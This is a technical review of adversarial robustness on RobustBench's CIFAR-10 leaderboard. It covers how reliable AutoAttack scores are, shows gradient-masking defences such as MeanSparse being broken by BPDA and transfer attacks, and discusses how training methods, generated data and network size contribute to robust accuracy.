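For 82 of the 98 networks in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, the best known accuracy equals the AutoAttack accuracy. For the other 16, it is lower. Eleven of these are ordinary residual networks whose developers added one more attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.13 points. The remaining five all contain an unusual component, and their scores fell by 0.37, 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points. AutoAttack appears accurate for conventional networks and much less so for networks with parts that interfere with the gradient. But the evidence is uneven, because nobody has submitted another attack for most of the 82.

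One entry, a small five-layer network trained so that its robustness can be proved, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.4 points. No such proof exists for the large networks at the top of the leaderboard.

### MeanSparse: a record that did not last

In 2024 a method called MeanSparse seemed to set a new record. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) added an operation before each activation function in the network with 73.71% robust accuracy. This raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28% without further training and hardly changed its clean accuracy.

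The operation first needs the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel over the training images. It then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the width of the flat region, and values around 0.2 worked well. Amini and colleagues argued that small variations around the mean contain little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. Blocking them should therefore make attacks harder with little loss of clean accuracy.

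The flat region has the same effect as rounding in the two-pixel example. Inside it, the output does not depend on the input, so the gradient is zero. Outside it, the gradient is normal, which is presumably why the method did not break the rule on gradients. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the operation masks gradients and tested whether masking explained the gain. They ran Square Attack on an 18-layer residual network and found that MeanSparse still helped. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalised changes to the values that the operation would block. With $\alpha = 0.35$, this attack lowered robust accuracy only from 55.50% to 55.26%, still well above the unmodified network's 51.56%.

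Neither Square Attack nor the adaptive attack was a strong enough test. Square Attack alone left that small network with an accuracy of 60.30% at $\alpha = 0.2$, while the two APGD attacks left only 50.37%, so the Square Attack result overstated the network's accuracy against a strong attacker. The adaptive attack changed the loss but, as Amini and colleagues describe it, still used the operation's own gradient, including its zeros.

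BPDA removes the zeros from the gradient by computing it as if the MeanSparse operation let everything through. When a later evaluation listed by RobustBench used APGD with BPDA, the record network's accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. The other MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-10 and the one on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, show the same pattern.

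| Network and dataset | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, an apparent gain of one to two points became a loss. The figures in the last column are still upper estimates, but they show no sign that MeanSparse improves robustness under this threat model.

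None of the three triggered the reliability flag, which depends on Square Attack finding images that the gradient attacks missed. On a well-trained robust network, Square Attack is so much weaker than APGD that it may find almost no such images even if the gradients are partly masked, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a score is right.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which compares the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary networks, still cites the withdrawn record. It calls the MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gives its robust accuracy as 75.28%. That figure comes from RobustBench's AutoAttack column, and the network ranks second by best known robust accuracy.

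### A neural-ODE block and a borrowed attack

The largest correction near the top of the table is to a 2021 defence that adds a neural-ODE block to a WRN-70-16. The block computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically instead of applying a fixed list of layers. Adding the block raised the network's AutoAttack accuracy from 66.58% to 71.28%.

The evaluators exposed the problem with a transfer attack, which did not need the gradient of the new block. They ran APGD on the original network and tested the resulting images on the modified one. This works here because the defence builds on the original network. Together with AutoAttack, the transfer attack reduced the robust accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the unmodified network. AutoAttack had raised the reliability flag for this entry.

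When a defence adds something to an existing network, transfer attacks are easy to run and take little compute because the original network is available for comparison. If a small addition to a finished network raises its AutoAttack accuracy by several points, the addition may have interfered with the attack.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty, because the test set is a sample of 10,000 images. With another 10,000 images of the same kind, the score would come out slightly different. For a robust accuracy of $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is

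$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7371 \times 0.2629}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0044,$$

or about 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the top entry therefore runs from about 72.8% to 74.6%.

Of the 19 gaps between adjacent ranks in the top 20, nine are smaller than 0.44 points, and two entries are tied at 64.20%. If the errors of two networks were independent, a gap would have to exceed roughly 1.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. Only the gap between the second and third entries, at 1.51 points, is that large.

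This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because all networks are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. The top two entries differ by 61 images, or 0.61 points. The standard error of that difference depends on the number of images on which only one of the two networks is robust. If there were 500 such images, the standard error would be 0.22 points and the gap would be unlikely to be chance. If there were 2,000, it would be 0.45 points and the gap could easily be chance. The table gives only totals, so a reader cannot tell how many there are.

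The calculation also assumes that the test images played no part in choosing the network, which is not always true. In their experiments with the 18-layer network, for example, Amini and colleagues kept the version from the training epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which makes the score slightly too high. The standard error also does not cover weak attacks, which always raise the score and can raise it by far more than half a point.

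### A table that has stopped growing

RobustBench has four leaderboards for small changes to images. One limits the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, instead of the largest single change. The counts for 2021 come from Croce and colleagues' paper, and those for 2026 come from Bunzel.

| Dataset and limit | Entries in 2021 | Entries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 63 | 98 |
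| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 14 | 38 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 6 | 30 |

The two l-infinity tables for CIFAR had the same 98 and 38 entries in April 2026. None is dated later than 2024, and the latest month given is August 2024. The WRN-94-16 leads its table at 73.71%, but the table has no recent entries, so better networks may exist outside it. One candidate is the transformer of Wu and colleagues, which scores 74.97% under AutoAttack. After MeanSparse, a lead of 1.26 points under AutoAttack alone is not enough to show that a network is more robust, especially one with an unusual architecture.

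### Do newer attacks lower the scores?

Better attacks have appeared since 2020, and their results suggest that the scores of conventional networks are only slightly too high. Melamed and colleagues improved the choice of target classes. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest, although a lower-scoring class may be an easier target. Their method, MALT, divides each class's gap to the predicted class by the rate at which a change to the image can close that gap. A class that trails by 3 but gains 3 per unit of change is an easier target than one that trails by 2 and gains 1. For one ImageNet image, the target that worked was the class the network ranked 52nd.

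MALT gave robust accuracies 0 to 0.07 points lower than AutoAttack on four robust CIFAR-100 networks, and 0.02 to 0.06 points lower on five ImageNet networks. It was also three to five times faster. RobustBench has since used MALT results to correct two CIFAR-100 entries, from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77%. Better targeting would help little on CIFAR-10, because AutoAttack already targets every wrong class there.

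Liu and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect by changing what the attack optimises. The cross-entropy loss rises as the probability of the correct class falls, but the attack succeeds only if some other class becomes more probable. In one of their examples, PGD reduced the correct class to 30.25%, but the attack failed because no other class had more than 20.24%. Another altered version of the same image left the correct class at 34.74%, which gives a lower loss, but succeeded because it raised a single wrong class to 57.45%.

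Their attack, SDM, therefore lowers the probability of the correct class first. It then lowers those of the runner-up wrong classes one after another, so that the most likely wrong class gains. Liu and colleagues replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack and tested both versions on networks they had trained with four methods. The version with SDM lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.25 to 0.54 points more than the original. SDM alone was on average 0.25 points weaker than the full AutoAttack but used 15% to 20% of the computation.

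These CIFAR-10 tests did not include the networks at the top of the leaderboard, so half a point only roughly indicates how far their scores might fall. A similar drop for every network would mostly preserve the ranking. Croce and colleagues have said they would replace AutoAttack if an attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it on many networks with a similar amount of computation. SDM does not yet qualify because Liu and colleagues chose several of its settings by experiment, and these may need adjusting for new networks.

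*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a network stays correct when the change to the image is random rather than chosen by an attacker. For each image that the network classifies correctly, it estimates the probability that noise drawn from the ball leaves the prediction correct, then averages over the images. An adversarially trained 18-layer network had a robust accuracy of 46.34% under AutoAttack but scored 99.63% on this measure for uniform noise of up to 0.03. An ordinarily trained network with 0% under AutoAttack still scored 97.64%. The difference became clear only with stronger noise. At 0.1, the adversarially trained network scored 96.59% and the ordinarily trained one 61.65%. A robust accuracy of 46% therefore means that a determined attacker can find a harmful change for about half of the images, not that the network fails on half of all slightly noisy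 images.

### Could AI agents find what AutoAttack misses?

BPDA and transfer attacks are well known, but at first nobody had applied them to the corrected entries. AI agents could in principle do this for every entry. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark for this task in March 2025. A language-model agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that defeat the defence. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simpler, more readable ones rewritten for teaching.

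The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the teaching versions. Another agent broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones. Much of the difficulty therefore seemed to come from working with untidy research code rather than from knowing how to attack a defence. These agents used language models from early 2025 or before, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages don't show what agents can do now.

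The experiment also does not compare the agents with AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included few variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one usually works on the others. Such variants make up most of RobustBench. A direct test would give agents the leaderboard's networks and ask them to lower the best known accuracy. Anyone with the altered images could easily check that they stay within 8/255 of the originals and that the network misclassifies them.

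## Which changes in training and data raised the CIFAR-10 record from 44% to 74%?

Between 2017 and 2024, the highest robust accuracy in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table rose by almost 30 points. These are the main steps, dated by the year of the paper.

| Year | What changed | Network | Added images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | WRN-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
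| 2019 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, weight averaging | WRN-70-16 | Real | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Stronger image augmentation | WRN-70-16 | Real | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Images from a better generator | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned blocks | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
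| 2024 | Larger network, more images | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

Most rows in the table differ from the row above in several ways. The 2020 network, for example, has about seven times as many parameters as the one above it. Experiments that retrain one network under different conditions give better evidence about causes, and their estimates of how much each change contributed are rather different from what the table suggests.

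### Robust overfitting and early stopping

The first step in the table, from standard adversarial training to TRADES, is a gain of nine points on the same architecture, but the TRADES loss appears to account for only about half a point of it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a new run of standard adversarial training on WRN-34-10 that reached 52.60%. The new run used the same network and loss as the original but some different settings, such as ten attack steps per update instead of seven.

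Much of the rest probably depends on when training stops. In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, so researchers train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can fall if training continues too long. They trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images under ten steps of PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although loss on attacked training images was still going down. They called this robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a researcher who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

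In the weight-perturbation paper, an 18-layer residual network reached its peak test robustness at epoch 103, when the network withstood about 60% of the attacks on its training images. At epoch 200 it withstood 84% of the attacks on training images but only 43% of those on test images, a robust generalisation gap of 41 points.

TRADES overfits in the same way. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end of training, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. The published TRADES result came from a version saved near the peak. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% for TRADES, and standard adversarial training, also stopped at its peak, reached 57.7% under the same attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the improvements on standard adversarial training published by then.

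Rice and colleagues also set aside 1,000 training images so that they could choose the stopping point without using the test images. They measured robust accuracy on the held-out images during training and kept the best version. For an 18-layer network, this version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set.

They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on that network. With penalties on large weights, Cutout (which blanks out a patch of each image) or MixUp (which blends two images and their labels), robust accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2%, always lower than with early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the decline, and the overfitting occurred at every network width they tried.

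### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Early stopping discards the second half of training, when the network is still learning a lot about its training images. Two later methods aim to make those epochs useful.

In weight averaging, the trainer keeps a second copy $\theta'$ of the weights and moves it a little towards the current weights $\theta$ after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

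Researchers test the averaged copy. It behaves somewhat like a vote among recent versions of the network, but only one network has to be run. With $\tau = 0.995$, a common choice, the influence of any one version halves after about 138 steps. The good versions from around the peak therefore lose their influence, and the copy overfits as the network does, only more slowly. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) observed this overfitting on a WRN-28-10 in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*.

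Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a second attack, this time on the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + v,\ x_i + \delta_i,\ y_i).$$

Here $v$ is the change to the weights, and the subscript $l$ marks the part in layer $l$. The limit is relative because weights differ in size between layers, and because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten doesn't change the output of a ReLU network.

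At each step, the trainer computes adversarial images with PGD, then shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. It computes the usual update at the shifted weights and then removes the shift. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the shift is at most half a percent of each layer's size. This adds about 8% to the training time.

If a tiny shift in the weights raises the loss steeply, the low training loss depends on a very exact fit to the training images. AWP steers training towards weights where the surrounding loss is flatter. In the AWP experiments, the loss around the weights was flat before the peak in test robustness and became sharper as the generalisation gap grew. Flatness alone is not enough. Among the methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest test robustness, because the network had not yet learned to resist enough of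 the training attacks. The direction of the shift also matters, since random shifts began to flatten the loss only when they were more than a hundred times larger than AWP's.

On the 18-layer network, AWP raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39% at the peak and from 44.44% to 54.73% at the end of training, which removed nearly all of the late decline. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes the gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and reports that larger weight shifts lower the peak. On WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack, AWP added 1.4 points to standard adversarial training and 3.1 points to TRADES, which reached 56.17%.

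Progress on this network slowed after that. The best later WRN-34-10 entry trained without added images reached 58.04%, although researchers submitted new losses and training schedules until 2024.

Rice and colleagues had found that Cutout and MixUp did not improve on early stopping, but both helped when combined with weight averaging. A related technique, CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, helped most. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix hardly changed peak robust accuracy but prevented the decline afterwards, so the weight average no longer included overfitted versions of the model. CutMix with weight averaging raised the best robust accuracy without added images from 57.14% to 60.07%. According to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a later version of part of this work, the model versions that were averaged had equal total accuracy but differed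 on individual images, and averaging benefits from such differences.

### Real images without labels

Schmidt and colleagues had argued that CIFAR-10 might be too small for robust training. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The photographs had no CIFAR-10 labels, so the researchers used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to label them. This classifier did not need to be robust, because it labelled only unaltered images. The researchers then trained the robust network on both sets, using the TRADES loss.

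Their WRN-28-10 reached 59.53%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives the clearest comparison at a fixed size. Its WRN-70-16 reached 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with additional photographs. This 8.7-point gain is nearly three times what AWP added to TRADES. Rice and colleagues found a similar effect on their 18-layer network, which reached 53.3% with early stopping alone and 59.8% with extra photographs as well. Adding photographs was the only technique they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone.

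More data also reduces overfitting. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 photographs to the training data for a WRN-28-10, its robust accuracy no longer declined late in training. Weight averaging still helped, so its benefit does not come only from reducing that decline.

Few datasets come with a large supply of similar unlabelled images, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive pictures, so researchers had reason to look for a substitute.

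### How generated images enter training

The substitute came from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to train both a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier. They drew images from the diffusion model, had the classifier label them, and trained the robust network on a mixture:

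$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \hat D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, g(x))\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the original training set, $\hat D$ is the distribution of generated images, $g(x)$ is the label from the ordinary classifier, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the original images.

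Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, simplified the labelling by using a diffusion model to generate images of a specified class and taking that class as the label. To build a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary WRN-28-10 and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated.

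An epoch in their set-up always contains 50,000 images, so adding images does not make it longer. With one million generated images, each epoch has 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each original about 120 times instead of 400, and on each generated image about 14 times. The run that reached 70.69% used 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, with originals making up one fifth of each epoch. The network therefore trained on each generated image fewer than two times on average, so memorising individual images would have helped it very little.

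### Why a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can help

The diffusion model is trained only on the same 50,000 images, which already contain most of the information a network needs to tell a cat from a ship. An ordinary classifier trained on them labels about 95% of new images correctly. Adversarial training needs more images because it enforces a constant prediction only within the cube of permitted changes around each training image, and a large network can satisfy 50,000 such constraints largely by memorising them. Each generated image adds another cube with a label that is usually right.

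Cropping, blending and patching images also add cubes, but these lie close to the existing ones. Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the real image most similar to each image altered with MixUp, Cutout or CutMix. The match usually came from the training set, whereas matches for images from 80 Million Tiny Images came from the training and test sets about equally often.

Gowal and colleagues state conditions under which training on generated images would work as well as training on the true distribution. The classifier that supplies the labels must be right on all realistic images. If the robust network has limited capacity, the generator must also reproduce the true distribution exactly. If the network has unlimited capacity, the generator only needs a nonzero chance of producing every realistic image, provided it never produces images that fool the labelling classifier. No real generator or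 classifier meets these conditions exactly, so the conditions explain how generated images can help but do not predict by how much.

Gowal and colleagues tested whether generated images need to look realistic by replacing the diffusion model with a much cruder generator. They fitted one Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew 100,000 extremely blurry samples from each distribution. A mixture of 80% originals and 20% blurry samples still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points, about as much as weight averaging or TRADES had in earlier experiments. Robust accuracy fell when the blurry samples made up more than half of the mixture.

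### Amount, quality and training time

On WRN-70-16, published robust accuracy rises from 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone to 64.20% with one million generated images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from the better diffusion model. The runs differ in more than their data; the 64.20% network, for instance, also used CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues report 60.07% with CutMix alone and 63.58% with generated images alone. These separate gains of 2.93 and 6.44 points total 9.37, but combining the methods gained only 7.06, so they partly solve the same problem.

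Wang and colleagues ran more controlled experiments on WRN-28-10. In the following one, they varied only the number of generated images and trained for 400 epochs each time. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and for the last checkpoint.

| Generated images | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
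| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images add nine points to the best checkpoint and eighteen to the last. The last checkpoint gains more because robust overfitting disappears at around 500,000 images. The next 49 million add just over one point. Five repeated runs with one million images varied by about 0.12 points, so the small differences further down the table are probably real.

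Larger sets of generated images help more when training is also longer. With 20 million images and a larger batch, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the accuracy of the last version from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the accuracy of the best version from 54.57% to 53.13%. Part of the apparent gain from data therefore comes from longer training, which would not have helped without the extra images.

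The quality of the generated images also matters. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones. Wang and colleagues varied it by changing the number of denoising steps. One million images made in five steps had an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.78% robust accuracy. With ten steps the figures were 2.5 and 62.81%, and with twenty steps 1.8 and 63.35%. A lower FID does not always bring higher robust accuracy, though. Images drawn without specifying a class had an FID of 1.96 at best but gave only 62.45%, less than the ten-step images. The labels are a likely reason, since a classifier had to label the images drawn without a class.

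These results help explain the step from 66.10% to 70.69%. Both runs used WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs and batches of 1,024 images, and the better run used only half as many generated images. The older diffusion model had an FID of 3.28. Most of the 4.6 points therefore seem to come from better images and labels, although other training details also differed. One difference was a slight softening of the labels, which added half a point in a separate test by Wang and colleagues.

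Some earlier techniques stop helping once millions of generated images are available. In the same experiments, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, and early stopping made almost no difference. The later records, 71.07% and 73.71%, came from using generated images and also changing the network.

### Gains claimed since 2024

Newer losses have added little when the data and network are held fixed. Cui, Tian and colleagues reworked the divergence term in TRADES in *Decoupled Kullback–Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). With WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images, their version has 67.73% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' network, but its clean accuracy is 0.28 points lower.

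Papers from 2025 and 2026 claim further gains, but none of the methods below appears in the April 2026 table. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 73.71% network first and the network by Cui and colleagues ninth.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports the best-supported of these gains. Diffusion models develop useful internal descriptions of images while they learn to remove noise. Huang and colleagues feed a slightly noisy copy of each clean training image to a frozen diffusion model and record its internal values. They then add a term to the training loss that falls as the classifier's internal values on the attacked version of the image become more similar to the recorded ones. The classifier doesn't use the diffusion model after training, so it runs no slower and should raise no new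 difficulty for AutoAttack.

| Network | Generated images | Without the new term | With the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |

Clean accuracy rose in all three cases, by 4.6 points in the first. But the gain in robust accuracy shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6 as the number of generated images grew, so the new term probably supplies some of the same information as the images. Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work as the guide, by replacing the diffusion model with a classifier of similar design trained on noisy inputs. Robust accuracy with one million images fell to 62.62%, below the result with no guide.

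Other claims look weaker when compared with a good baseline. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) proposes a loss that raises a WRN-34-10's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 25.70% to 27.20% but lowers its clean accuracy from 58.56% to 52.98%. In the same comparison, TRADES reaches 27.17% under AutoAttack with a clean accuracy of 61.14%, though it takes about one and a half times as long to train.

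*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to an 18-layer residual network, which raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 49.27% under the strongest attack in the comparison. The 44.28% baseline is low, however. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a network of the same size without such a module, trained with a fast method. Because the module rescales activations, it should also be tested against an attack designed for it, given what happened to MeanSparse.

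That fast method comes from work that aims to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training rather than set records. Fast methods replace the many attack steps per update with one or very few, at the risk that the network suddenly learns to resist only the weak attack. The method's basic version failed this way in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and only multi-step training with weight averaging did better in the comparison, using several times as much computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, instead train on clean images first and switch to adversarial examples later. They report similar or better robustness with 8% to 25% less computation.

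## How much do width, depth and block design matter?

With the same data and training recipe, a larger network is more robust, but each doubling in size adds less than the one before. This is hard to see on the leaderboard, because most of its large networks were also trained on more images. Rebuffi et al. and Gowal et al. each used a single recipe to train networks of several sizes. The robust accuracies below come from their papers, except the 56.66%, which comes from RobustBench.

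| Network | Parameters | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 11 million | 50.64% | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 266.8 million | 57.14% | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| WRN-106-16 | 415.5 million | – | 64.58% | – |

With one million generated images, the three steps add 4.07, 3.47 and 0.38 points, or about 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 points per doubling of the parameters. The gain per doubling shrinks in much the same way in the other two columns, to about 0.9 points between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16.

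The gain from the last increase in size may be due to chance. It amounts to 38 test images, and when Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with CutMix ten times, the results had a spread of ±0.24 points. The larger networks were also trained with no more images or epochs than the smaller ones, and they may need more of both to show their full advantage. The shrinking gains therefore show how much size helps when the training recipe is fixed.

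Training data can matter more than network size. The 18-layer network trained with 100 million generated images is more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained without any, although the WRN-70-16 has 24 times as many parameters. The effect of data augmentation also depends on network size. When Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix to a training set with 500,000 extra photographs, robust accuracy fell by 1.0 point on WRN-28-10 and rose by 0.7 points on WRN-70-16.

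Gowal and colleagues studied when network size matters most. They treated the output of one image generator as the real data and tested networks on new images from it. In one experiment, only 1% of the training images came from that generator, covering all ten classes, and the other 99% were blurry Gaussian samples. WRN-70-16 beat the 18-layer network by 17.37 points. The difference was much smaller when most of the training images came from the generator, so a large network can partly make up for poor training images.

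### Separating width from depth

The networks in the table differ in both width and depth. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained four wide residual networks without added images, and two of the steps from one network to the next change either width or depth, but not both.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Parameters | Standard cropping | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 36.5 million | 54.44% | 57.50% |
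| WRN-34-10 | 5 | 46.2 million | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 | 184.5 million | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 266.8 million | 57.17% | 60.07% |

One more block per stage adds about 10 million parameters and 0.6 to 0.7 points. Doubling the width adds 138 million parameters and 0.6 to 1.2 points. The last step, to a narrower network more than twice as deep, adds another 0.8 to 1.5 points. Some of these differences are close to the variation between runs, but the results suggest that depth gives more robustness per parameter than width.

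### Why a wider network can be less stable

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) split robust accuracy into clean accuracy and what they call perturbation stability. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every permitted change, whether or not that class is correct.

They trained 34-layer wide residual networks with TRADES, using widening factors of 1, 5 and 10 and six values of the weight $\beta$ from 6 to 21. They repeated each run three times and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. The first three rows use the standard weight of 6, and the last three use the best weight for each width.

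| Widening factor | Weight β | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At a weight of 6, the wider networks classify more clean images correctly but change their predictions more often under attack. From width factor 5 to 10, the two effects roughly cancel, and robust accuracy falls slightly. A larger weight restores stability. At the best weight for each width, all three networks have a stability of about 72%, and the wider ones are more robust because their clean accuracy is higher.

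Researchers had often tuned the weight on a small network and reused it on a large one, because tuning a large network takes a lot of compute. On the widest network, reusing the weight lowered the score by 2.25 points, more than the 0.82 points that separate width factors 5 and 10 when both are tuned. Comparisons of network sizes at a fixed weight may therefore understate the benefit of width.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a faster way to choose the weight. They tune it on a very narrow network and record the ratio of the ordinary loss to the extra loss under attack at the end of training. They then train a wider network, adjusting the weight throughout to hold that ratio. For WRN-34-10, this gave a weight of 16.43 and a robust accuracy of 56.46%, about the same as manual tuning, and took 50 GPU hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack, the method reached 54.73%, against 53.08% for the original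 TRADES network. With extra photographs, it reached 60.02% on WRN-28-10 and 61.84% on WRN-28-20, which has twice the width and about four times the parameters.

They explain the lower stability using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For example, the two-pixel classifier's score has a Lipschitz constant of 5 when a change is measured by its largest pixel change. An attacker who stays within the ball can raise a network's loss by at most $\varepsilon$ times the loss's Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with $H$ layers of width $m$, Wu and colleagues proved that the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. Making the network ten times wider raises this limit by a factor of about 3.2.

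The proof holds only if the weights stay very close to their starting values and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than a small constant divided by $H^6(\log m)^3$. For 34 layers, $H^6$ is about 1.5 billion, so the result does not apply to changes of 8/255. It is also only an upper limit, so the real gradient could stay the same while the limit grows. Better evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who measured larger gradients in wider networks during adversarial training.

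### Taking capacity out of the last stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the standard layout, with the same number of blocks in every stage, works well for robust training. They started from WRN-34-10 and tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. They trained the resulting 125 networks with standard adversarial training and compared them under 20-step PGD.

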